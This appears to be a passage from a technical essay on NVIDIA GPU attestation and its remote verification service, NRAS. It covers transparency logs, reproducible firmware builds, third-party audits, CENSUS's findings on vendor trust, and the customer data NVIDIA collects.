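Google's *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses this approach for software that processes data from people's phones. Google publishes signed endorsements of the software to Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Before a phone sends data, it can check for an *inclusion proof*, the log operator's signed statement that an endorsement is in the log.

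The independent operator matters because a dishonest one could show different readers different versions of the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this requires outside witnesses or readers who compare what they have seen. If NVIDIA ran the log without either of these checks, customers would have much the same problem they have now.

There appears to be no public transparency log for GPU manifests. NVIDIA describes the RIM service as a centralized repository that it maintains itself, and presents this as an advantage because customers don't have to keep their own. A group of customers could build a partial substitute by regularly downloading every manifest and publishing the hashes, since NVIDIA lets anyone list the manifest identifiers without credentials. The group would notice a changed manifest, but could miss one that NVIDIA gave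 only to a targeted customer. That customer would have to check its own copy against the published hashes, and a customer using NRAS has no copy because NRAS tokens contain results and not the manifests behind them.

A log of device certificates would be less useful than a log of manifests. Website owners can watch a certificate log for entries with their domain names, but nobody outside NVIDIA knows which GPUs exist, so a false certificate would look like one for a real new GPU.

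Reproducible firmware builds would also give customers more protection. A build is *reproducible* if anyone can compile the published source code into an identical file, which therefore has the same hash. Reviewers could then read the code and match it to the measurement in a GPU's report. NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer this for its closed GPU firmware.

Publishing source code isn't always enough. Trask and colleagues relied on a Google operating system with open source code and an externally validated build process, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because the process needs Google's private signing keys.

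Outsiders can audit closed source code if the manufacturer gives them private access. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, has a program for such audits called S.A.F.E. Under S.A.F.E., the security company NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, a security component for building into chips, and found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. A published review shows that qualified outsiders examined the firmware using a common method. It doesn't certify that the firmware is safe, because NCC Group explains that S.A.F.E. has no concept of passing or failing.

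There appears to be no published S.A.F.E. review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware and no comparable public audit of NRAS, though NVIDIA may have commissioned private ones. A published review would be useful to a GPU customer only if it let the customer match the reviewed build to a manifest, which is difficult while NVIDIA doesn't give the measurement records meaningful names.

Independent researchers can report vulnerabilities in any NVIDIA product or cloud service through the company's disclosure program, which pays no rewards and requires participants to get NVIDIA's written permission before publishing. This is a reasonable way to get bugs fixed before attackers learn of them, but a poor way to expose misconduct by NVIDIA, because a participant who found a manifest approving a backdoor would need NVIDIA's consent to warn anyone else.

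### What CENSUS concluded about vendor trust

In its 2025 tests of H100s on early-access Google Cloud machines, CENSUS examined how much its setup depended on vendors. It checked the CPU evidence both by hand with Intel's certificates and through Intel's Trust Authority. It used NRAS to check the GPU evidence.

CENSUS found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. Its criticisms were about what customers couldn't check themselves. For example, without full source code for the firmware that starts the confidential VM, a customer must either trust that firmware or do a great deal of reverse engineering.

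CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key. Intel could use this private key to re-sign an altered CPU report, and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but the finding shows that the way a manufacturer provisions keys can let it forge evidence, even without a backdoor in the chip.

The finding most relevant to NRAS concerns Intel's hosted verifier, Trust Authority. CENSUS warned that a customer who doesn't compare Trust Authority's token with the original CPU report has moved the root of trust from the hardware to an online service. It had a concrete reason for the warning, because it had found a bug during testing and reported it to Intel. CENSUS described the bug as non-malicious and didn't publish the details. In its conclusions, it criticized the "implicit expansion of the trust boundary to vendor-managed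 APIs".

This supports the objection that a hosted verifier requires users to trust more, but most of the direct evidence is about Intel and Google. CENSUS didn't report testing NVIDIA's local verifier or trying to check the NRAS enclave. It shared the first version of its report with Google and Intel for comment, and the report's document history doesn't mention NVIDIA.

### What NVIDIA learns about its customers

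Attestation also gives NVIDIA information about who is using its GPUs. In the terms from September 2026, NVIDIA lists the following data:

- names, email addresses and details of what the customer is entitled to use
- metadata about use of the services
- attestation data from devices
- usage data from the attestation SDK
- IP addresses
- each GPU's "device unique identity key pair" and certificates

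The last item is oddly worded, because a key pair includes the private key, and anyone with a GPU's private identity key could impersonate that GPU. This is probably careless drafting, since NVIDIA's privacy notice for NRAS mentions only the device's "unique identity" and certificates, and a verifier needs only public keys. Gu and colleagues also describe the private key as inaccessible outside one of the GPU's own processors. NVIDIA should still correct the wording, because customers can't inspect the factory process to confirm that it keeps no copies of private keys.

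NVIDIA says that it uses the IP addresses and device information to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and that it deletes the data when it no longer needs it for them, but it doesn't give a maximum retention period. The September 2026 terms let NVIDIA audit customers' usage records but don't give customers a right to audit how NVIDIA handles their data.

From attestation requests, NVIDIA could work out roughly how many GPUs a customer has, which driver versions they run and when they restart, though the evidence doesn't contain model weights or users' prompts. A sudden increase in new device identities could reveal a company's expansion before the company announces it.

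The data could also show where GPUs are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researchers who think the H100's confidential-computing hardware could plausibly be used to prove a chip's location to regulators. NRAS doesn't offer such proof, but a device identity combined with an IP address can already suggest a country or a data center. A government could order NVIDIA to hand over those records.

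How much NVIDIA learns depends on which machine contacts it. If the rented VM calls NRAS directly, NVIDIA may see the data center's IP address. If the company's key server forwards the evidence, NVIDIA sees the key server's address instead, but still receives the GPU's identity. With a local verifier, NVIDIA doesn't receive the full report, but the verifier's OCSP requests still contain the serial numbers of GPU certificates. Its manifest requests also reveal which driver and VBIOS versions the company uses, unless the company downloads the manifests in bulk and keeps its own copies.
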